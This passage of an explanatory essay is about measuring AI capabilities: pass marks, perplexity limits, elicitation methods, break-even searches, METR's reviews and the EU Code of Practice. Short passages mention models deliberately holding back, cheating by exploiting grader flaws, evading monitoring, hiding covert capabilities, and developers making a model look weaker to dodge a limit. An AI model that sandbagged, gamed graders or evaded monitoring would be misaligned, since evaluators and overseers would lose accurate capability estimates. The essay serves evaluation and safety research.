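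An evaluator could separate the explanations by giving the same model the same tasks and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ask for the best possible patch, ready to merge | The model could do better but was aiming lower |
| Supply the project's written standards | The model didn't know what the maintainers wanted |
| Allow a second attempt without comments | The model needed more computation or a fresh start |
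| Allow a second attempt with a reviewer's comments | If the gain is larger than without comments, the model had trouble finding its own faults |

If none of these helped, the model probably couldn't do much better within that budget. Recording how much of its budget the agent had left when it submitted its work would also help. If an agent that stopped early improves when asked for its best, it was doing just enough. If it doesn't improve, it may have had no better approach to try.

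Neither METR study made these comparisons, so both readings remain possible. The kernel experiments with gpt-oss-120b come closer, because the model's separate attempts fell well short of what it achieved by building on earlier solutions. But the experimenters scored speed throughout, so the shortfall came from the limits of single attempts, not from aiming only to pass.

### Work that has to satisfy an employer

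Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But if an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

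A model can easily have a high average score without producing any acceptable work. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time. It meets all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. If the rate were 95%, it would meet all 20 in 36% of attempts, and at 99% it would do so in 82%. Real requirements aren't independent, and some matter more than others, but the example shows how a strict pass mark can hide a long period of improvement and then make progress look sudden.

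Two of the failures are hard to explain as a lack of effort, because both models did extra work that made the result worse. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, the same mistake that evaluators can make with a generation limit. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but its chart contained far too much information, while the one Epoch's designer had made was simple.

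Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a further test that Epoch published in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but when Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

On the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, but this is only weak evidence that they were indifferent to quality. An agent that stops as soon as it has something acceptable would do this, but so would one that aims for the best result and wrongly thinks its first draft is excellent. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. The Go programs had a similar problem when their estimates were too noisy to show which of two winning moves was better.

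A pass mark can both overstate how useful a model's output is and understate the quality the model can reach. Suppose a coding agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would merge 30 of its patches, but would merge 50 if someone had asked the agent to follow the project's standards. A company that expects 60 finished patches will be disappointed. One that reviews the work and concludes that the agent can manage only 30 will underestimate it. These errors don't cancel out, because the first is about how much of the present output is usable and the second is about how much the agent could make usable.

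### A higher bar

A stricter pass mark can tell us more. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, so the benchmark can still show improvement.

It can't show improvement beyond a mergeable patch, though, and the highest achievable score may be below 100%. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once merged. If the grading in another test is equally inconsistent, a model could write excellent code and still lose points over matters of taste. A model could also raise its score by learning what reviewers like to see, without fixing bugs they tend to miss.

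The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects. A project counts as a success if the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, the index has 240 projects from 23 fields, and the most common failure was work below a professional standard, at 45.6% of failures, while another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects successfully when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In Anthropic's results from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

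Those scores separate models that a saturated test would put close together. But the index still has a pass mark. An agent gets the same credit whether its work is slightly better than the professional's or far better, and the maximum score would mean only that the agent had matched one professional on each project. As with maintainers' reviews, an agent might also succeed with work that looks finished to a judge but would disappoint the client later.

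Speed contests have no upper pass mark. In the kernel competitions that TTT-Discover's results were compared with, a program must still give correct answers, but each saving in running time improves its score. The best possible score depends on the processor and the task, and usually nobody knows it. A contestant can tune a program to the inputs that the organizers time, even if it then runs worse on others, or exploit a flaw in the check for correct answers. A contest that scores only speed also gives no credit for other qualities, such as whether people can read or maintain the code.

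### Games played for chips

Card games with betting also have an open-ended score. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates two-player games similar to poker. In one of them, each player gets three private cards from an eight-card deck and can look at an opponent's card at a 50% risk of losing a chip. Twelve language models played 40,412 matches across 50 such games. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so that neither benefited from better cards.

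The researchers told the models to maximize the number of chips they won on average, and they rated them by the same quantity. The players therefore had a reason to enlarge their margins, and the evaluators recorded them. If models *i* and *j* play a match, the expected margin is

α*ᵢ* − α*ⱼ*

where each α is a model's strength in chips per game, and the strengths of all twelve add up to zero. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate, at +0.72, and Llama 3.3 70B the lowest, at −2.56. The first six models were too close for their order to be certain.

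Counting only wins gave a somewhat different ranking, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77. Some of the difference may be luck, but a good player can also lose most deals by giving up weak hands after losing only a few chips, then winning more chips with strong ones.

Shadarevian and colleagues also calculated perfect play for 27 games. Perfect play here means an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The best models did as well against equilibrium play as it does against itself, which is the best average result any strategy can achieve against it. Weaker models lost to it.

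Models can still win more against imperfect opponents. In a separate test against fixed programs, telling a model its opponent's strategy raised its result by about 0.7 chips per game. Without that information, the models had scored lower than they could have. Standard chess engines have the same problem in odds games.

When the games become too easy, the program can produce harder ones. On the eight hardest of the 50 games, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 3.3 to 5.6 chips per game. Part of this increase came from larger stakes, and adjusting for them reduced it from 1.7 times to 1.35 times. New games also prevent models from memorizing solutions. But a score in chips can still mislead if a few high-stakes games dominate it or if a model wins most of its chips from very weak opponents. Shadarevian and colleagues adjusted for opponents' strength, and their results were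 similar when they left out the weakest model.

### Perplexity

Developers also have a measure without a pass mark that needs no tasks or opponents. In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. If it gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

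and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

A pass/fail test of the same skill would count a prediction as correct if the model's most likely token was the right one. A model that gave that token a probability of 51% would score the same as one that gave it 99%, although their losses on it would be 0.67 and 0.01. Pretraining also reduces this same loss, so the model keeps improving after its best guess is right. For this narrow skill, training rewards every improvement and the loss records it, so neither of the two usual causes of hidden ability applies.

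The loss has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly. For example, a programmer may be equally likely to choose either of two names for a variable. Perplexity also doesn't translate directly into abilities people care about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity.

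OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to use the measure anyway. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and published OpenAI's own figures. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main proposal, which is that developers agree on limits set by perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (the loss *L*) of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural.

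OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year at first and then by about 14% a year. The held-out sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

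The same figures show how much perplexity leaves out. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was much more capable, but its pretraining score was only slightly different. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this his first objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of OpenAI models by loss and by an overall capability score. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 also had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o.

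| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Reinforcement learning after pretraining accounted for much of the gap. A model's loss therefore doesn't set an upper bound on how capable developers can make it, just as a chess network's results in ordinary games did not show how well it would play at odds after further training.

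In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its perplexity before later training. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved (95% interval 35% to 75%).

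If this also held for the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. The estimate also comes from a period when developers could freely improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would probably put more effort into later training, so progress might slow by less than half.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the number worse on purpose. Changes to how they train a model might raise its loss without making it less capable, so they could avoid the limit with almost no sacrifice. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite if the test text includes one, but it could still be extremely capable. A developer facing a limit wants the model to look weak, which is the reverse of the usual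 aim in gaming a benchmark.

Even honest developers could report figures that aren't comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 210 on a passage. If one splits it into 300 tokens and the other into 350, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.60. The second would appear to have crossed Pachocki's range, although both predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. The choice of text could matter too, since recent models train on more code, but Ivanov's results were much the same for code, web pages and other writing.

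The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will behave in ways their developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that developers could also use the time to find better training methods.

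Kaplan therefore wants to track three quantities besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what a safety limit is meant to control, but measuring them brings back the difficulties that perplexity avoids. Developers would need tasks hard enough for the strongest models to fail some, and a way to know that a model had performed as well as it could.

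## Getting the most out of the same model

Elicitation is evaluators' term for bringing out a model's best performance. Mostly it means changing what surrounds the model, such as the instructions, the budget, the tools or the number of attempts. Each gain raises the lower bound on what the model can do. Anyone who relies on a model being too weak to cause harm needs an upper bound, which elicitation does not provide.

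### Asking for the best result

The easiest method is to change the request. The company with the slow database query could ask for the fastest version the agent can write, explain that the score depends on speed, and tell the agent to keep working until its budget runs out. The company would also have to log the query's running time.

In Go, playing for points more than doubled the SAI network's average winning margin, and the network still won almost as often. This is the clearest measurement of the effect of changing a system's goal. The closest 2026 figure for language models is a gain of about 0.7 chips per game when researchers told the models their opponent's strategy, but this gave the models new information and did not change their goal.

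Asking a model for something new takes little more than a longer prompt and a scoring program, but the model may misread the request. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release and saw it occasionally misinterpret nuanced instructions in difficult software tasks. On an open-ended research task, it focused on poor measures of success.

The prompt also has to mention anything that the grader will penalize. The prompt described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* tells models not to modify a project's tests. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a method and update the tests to match. Its correct solution would then fail the original tests, and the model would appear unable to fix the problem.

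If the score stays the same under the new request, the model may already have been performing as well as it could, or it may have habits from training that one sentence in a prompt does not change.

### Larger budgets

Running the same tasks several times with different limits is the obvious way to test a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends a method that needs fewer runs, which is to calculate how completed runs would have scored under a lower limit. Both scores come from the same run, so luck cannot explain the difference. But an agent that had known about the lower limit might have paced itself differently. Epoch's setup, for example, tells the model after every turn how many tokens it has left.

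How much a larger budget helps depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, more spending raised success on Cybench, a test of offensive security skills, but did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS v1, a test of defensive ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on BOTS v1 and cost less than some of the weaker runs.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with improving another language model by training it further. On HumanEval, a programming test, the first half of the agent's token budget added 51.8 points to the trained model's score and the second half added 9.8. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half, and the last 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points.

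On harder tasks, scores stopped rising because the agent used its extra tokens to refine its initial strategy. A larger token budget did not lead it to a different strategy when the task needed one.

Starting again can help get more out of the same model. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared one long run with many separate ones. It tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, using Elo to rate each system against itself at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving over the whole range.

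The baseline for these gains is a set of independent attempts of equal length. If ten attempts compete against one more of the same kind and the best attempt wins, the group of ten wins 10 times out of 11, because each attempt is equally likely to be the best. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 Elo points, so independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, if someone can pick out the best one.

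A single long run can beat a series of fresh sessions at first because the agent builds on its earlier work. Past a certain length, though, the agents gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. From there, an evaluator gets more from the next million tokens by using them for a fresh session.

Large budgets are expensive, since 100 million tokens is a thousand times 100,000. Even a large budget may be too small, because some of the score curves McFadyen and colleagues measured had not leveled off by the highest limit they tested. They warn that as models get better at using extra computation, tests at low budgets may miss a growing share of what the models can do.

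Tillman (2026) points out in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving well past the largest amount of computation they used on any one task in training. An evaluator who knows that amount therefore can't assume the model will stop improving there.

### Better tools and scaffolding

A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its task. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and controls when the run ends. A model with a poor scaffold may fail because it cannot edit a file reliably, even if it can identify the correct edit.

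On 12 February 2026, Epoch upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits of its SWE-bench Verified setup and retested important models. It reports that their performance improved "significantly" but gives no figure. Because all three changed at once, we can't credit the improvement to the scaffold alone. ARC-AGI-3 provides a clearer measurement. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 percentage points higher on it with OpenAI's own software than with the standard software.

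Epoch's scaffold is still simple. The model takes one action at a time and sees the result. It has a command line and two tools for editing files, which Epoch chose partly because they match the tools leading developers' models commonly use. The limits are 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of text the system has already processed. Epoch has seen models reach these limits only in odd cases, such as getting stuck in a loop, so an even larger budget would probably add little on this benchmark.

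An upgrade mainly takes engineers' time. It also breaks the comparison with older results, and by default Epoch's chart now shows only scores from the new version. Better tools can also create new ways to cheat, so Epoch blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. If a scaffold contains a lot of expert knowledge about the task, some of the credit belongs to the scaffold's author.

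### Repeated attempts

A model that rarely succeeds may still succeed if it can try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. A single attempt would make the task look almost impossible for the model. Someone who keeps trying until the first success would need 20 attempts on average.

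The formula assumes that every task has the same 5% chance. A model that always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others also has an average success rate of 5%, but 50 attempts at each task would still solve only 5% of them. Real results usually fall between these cases. In the experiment with partial credit for code, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward solved an average of 40.6% of problems with one attempt at each and 57.6% with 16. If every problem had been equally hard for it, 16 attempts would have solved nearly all of them.

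A success among 50 attempts counts as capability only if someone can recognize it. Suppose a checker always accepts a correct answer but sometimes accepts a wrong one, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. For a model with a 5% chance per attempt and a limit of 50 attempts, the results are:

| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts | Chance that the user ends up with a correct answer |
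|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 100% | 5% |

If the checker accepts everything, the other 49 attempts add nothing. If it wrongly accepts 5%, about half of the accepted answers are wrong, and raising the limit to 5,000 attempts would not lower that share. Repeated attempts are therefore a much better measure of a model's usefulness for proofs, working exploits and fast programs than of its usefulness for advice that nobody can check until years later.

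Users of the model also need access to the checker. If an evaluator counts successes with an answer key that no user would have, the 92% shows that the model's outputs include correct answers, but not that a user could identify them.

### Fine-tuning on a few good examples

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The evaluator collects a small number of excellent solutions, trains the model on them briefly and then tests it on different tasks. This can help when a model can do good work but its earlier training has made another kind of answer more likely.

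*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a version in which the model trains on labels it generated itself, with no human examples. One task was to guess a blogger's gender from their writing, which language models do far better than people. Neither prompting with people's unreliable labels nor the training that companies give their commercial models brought out all of this ability.

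In kernel experiments from 2026, TTT-Discover trained a model on thousands of its own attempts instead of a few examples. Training for the best score cut the best kernel's running time by 42%, and a full run cost about $500. Outsiders often can't fine-tune a model, because that requires access to its weights or to a training service that the developer controls.

Unsupervised elicitation failed when the researchers secretly preferred any poem that mentioned the sun. The model could not know this, so its judgments were no better than random. It might have learned the rule from a few examples labeled by the researchers, but then they would have taught it something new.

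When a model scores higher after fine-tuning, the training may have added new ability or brought out ability it already had. The same is true of the chess networks that Leela's developers retrained for odds games. The number of training examples helps distinguish the two. Twenty solved problems can't contain much chemistry, so if they raise a model's chemistry score from 20% to 70% on unrelated questions, most of the chemistry was already in the model. If the same gain takes 100,000 examples, the model probably learned much of the chemistry from them.

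### Searching for the break-even point

These methods show that a model can do better than it did, but not where its limit is. To look for a limit, an evaluator can make the task harder until the model fails half the time, as SAI's developers did when they found that their strong networks could give up about 6.6 points. The procedure is:

1. Choose a target that can become stricter by degrees, and start where the model always succeeds.
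2. Tighten the target until the model succeeds in about half of its attempts. This is the break-even point.
3. Keep the budget the same, ask for the best possible result and see whether the break-even point moves.
4. Go back to the original goal, increase the budget and see whether it moves.
5. Try other scaffolds and fresh starts in the same way.

Suppose a company's delivery vans drive 1,000 kilometers a day, and it asks an agent for a plan shorter than 900 kilometers, with a budget of 1 million tokens. The agent succeeds in all 40 of its runs, with plans that average 893 kilometers. The company might conclude that the agent can save it about 11%. A search for the break-even point produces these invented results, in successes out of 40:

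| Target | Told to meet the target, 1 million tokens | Told to find the shortest plan, 1 million tokens | Told to meet the target, 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 km | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 850 km | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| 820 km | 29 | 27 | 39 |
| 800 km | 20 | 21 | 34 |
| 780 km | 9 | 10 | 28 |
| 760 km | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 740 km | 0 | 0 | 8 |

At the original budget, the break-even point is 800 kilometers, so the first test understated the possible savings by 93 kilometers. Asking for the shortest plan doesn't change the break-even point, because the agent misses that target half the time and already has every reason to try hard, so its indifference to the margin no longer conceals what it can do. If the new goal had lowered the point to 770, that would probably have meant the agent had been giving up early on targets it thought were impossible.

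Using ten times as many tokens moves the break-even point from 800 to 760 kilometers, so the token budget had limited the earlier result. With 40 runs per target, each break-even point is uncertain by about 12 kilometers either way, so if 100 million tokens moved it to 755, the difference could easily be luck.

The middle column also needs the fewest runs because its goal doesn't mention a target. The evaluator can compare the same 40 plans with every target, while each of the other columns needs 280 runs.

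Some tasks have no distance in kilometers to adjust, so their difficulty must be measured in other ways. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) varied the length of a task for 205 models, required exact answers and counted a length as passed only if a majority of attempts succeeded. A model is therefore very unlikely to get a high score by guessing alone, although lucky guesses can still inflate a score that reflects real ability. METR measures difficulty by how long a task would take a human expert, as its researcher Ajeya Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

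The search for a model's upper bound ends early if the evaluator runs out of hard tasks. METR gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to find that bound quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR could not find the bound and said it would need to develop more hard tasks.

### "Did not try" and "cannot"

If an agent stops early but does better when given a stricter target, it was not trying for the best result. An agent that uses its whole budget, tries several approaches and gets the same result under every goal is probably close to the best it can do with that setup. For cases in between, an evaluator can supply the first step of a good solution. If the agent then finishes the task, it was able to carry out the solution but not to find it.

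A refusal also looks like a failure in a pass/fail log, so evaluators testing for dangerous abilities want versions of a model without its safety training.

A model may also hold back deliberately. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged this unlikely for GPT-5 after an AI system had reviewed the model's reasoning. The same review detected many cases of cheating, which makes a model look more capable than it is. An agent has more to gain from exploiting a flaw in the grader as a target gets harder to meet honestly, so evaluators need to read some of the successes near the break-even point as well as the failures.

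When more effort stops improving the score, that is weaker evidence of a limit than it appears. The agent may be refining a bad strategy, or the evaluator may be using the wrong search. One chess engine's win rate at queen odds fell with a larger search, but a different search method, search-contempt, raised it to 82%.

Progress can also come in rare jumps. Suppose a better solution depends on an idea that an agent has a 1% chance of finding in every million tokens. The agent has an 82% chance of making no progress in 20 million tokens, but a 95% chance of finding the idea within 300 million. A flat curve over the first 20 million tokens is therefore very weak evidence about what will happen in the next 280 million.

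Some tasks limit how well any agent can do. If a mathematician proved that no delivery plan can be shorter than 735 kilometers, no agent's break-even point could be lower than that, whatever its budget. Nobody has a proof like this for the abilities that worry safety researchers, such as writing malicious software or automating AI research.

### Why upper bounds matter

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage. A lower bound on the model's capability can refute this argument but can't establish it, because the model may be more capable than the bound shows.

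METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much can depend on getting the most out of a model. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but called the report's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. Other evidence persuaded METR that the model wasn't capable enough, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating an important field.

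The second kind of evidence is useful because large numbers of people using a model for months try more prompts, tools and budgets than any evaluator could. But it becomes available only after release, and it doesn't exist for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

The August report covered the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gave METR's best guess that this risk was low as of July. The main reason was again the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

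METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as the first limitation, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. If they do, the main reason for METR's agreement is weaker too.

METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data for a further review, which covered the report's section on automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

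An argument from limited capability also has to be made again for each new model, and the evidence is getting harder to collect. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. In November, METR published its latest measurements under a title that describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

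### What the rules require

Developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act by following the Code of Practice, but they may choose another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The Code's rules for the most advanced models appear in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They require elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimizes the risk of underestimating a model or of the model deceiving its testers. Suitable methods include adjusting computation, scaffolds, tools and prompts, as well as fine-tuning. At a minimum, developers must match two groups:

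- people who might misuse the model, in their ability to get results out of it
- the products that will contain the model, in the tools and scaffolds they provide

The European Commission cites these two requirements in its guidance on AI agents.

Matching likely misusers affects how many attempts a test should allow. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' practices with the Code. For Anthropic, it lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and results from five attempts in some tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, five attempts include a success only 23% of the time. Someone who could make 50 attempts and recognize a success would get one 92% of the time.

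The Code also requires developers to define levels of risk, mainly by capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer can show that a model has not reached a level only with an upper bound on what the model can do. Nobody can measure that bound directly, so the Code adds a safety margin, which must allow for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements and safeguards that fail. The Code sets no number for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate" for the risk.

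Past gains from elicitation could help to set a safety margin. Suppose a company would need stronger safeguards once an agent can do tasks that take an expert 100 hours, and it measures its new model's break-even point at 20 hours, a margin of a factor of five. If larger budgets doubled the last model's break-even point after its release, and better scaffolds doubled it again, the company should expect the new model to reach 80 hours. That leaves 20 hours to cover any errors in the measurement.

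One provision of the Code looks weak because it lets a developer treat a new model as similar in safety to an older one partly on the grounds that it scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks. If both models score 99%, the benchmarks can't show whether the new one is far stronger. But the developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, and must use a sufficiently wide margin.

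Companies also write their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's has an early-warning threshold, a kind of safety margin meant to prompt action before a model becomes dangerous. How a company responds to inconclusive evidence matters as much as the threshold. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Developers who follow the EU Code, by contrast, agree to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

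### Best performance and ordinary use

Critics can fairly object that a score obtained with a huge budget, an expert's scaffold and 50 attempts overstates what ordinary users will see. It does, and a company deciding whether to buy a coding agent should ignore it. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) complains that evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what they mean by the word. Much of the disagreement about elicitation goes away once each number comes with its question:

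| Number | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Success rate on one attempt with ordinary settings | What will a typical user get? |
| Success rate over 50 attempts with a reliable checker | What can a persistent user get if they can recognize success? |
| Break-even point at a stated budget | How hard a task can the model do about half the time? |
| Best result after fine-tuning | What could someone with access to the weights make from the model? |

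The Code's two minimum requirements cover both ends of this range, since they apply to likely misusers as well as ordinary products. The gap between the ends also tends to shrink, because a scaffold that only specialists use one year may be part of a product the next.

The objection is stronger when evaluators put in more effort than any real user or attacker would. A result that took ten engineers six months is a poor guide to what a lone criminal could do. Reporting the cost lets readers judge this. If a model has a 5% chance of success and each attempt costs $2, a success costs $40 on average. That is little money for someone who needs only one success and can recognize it, but a customer who pays for a single attempt will get a failure 19 times out of 20.
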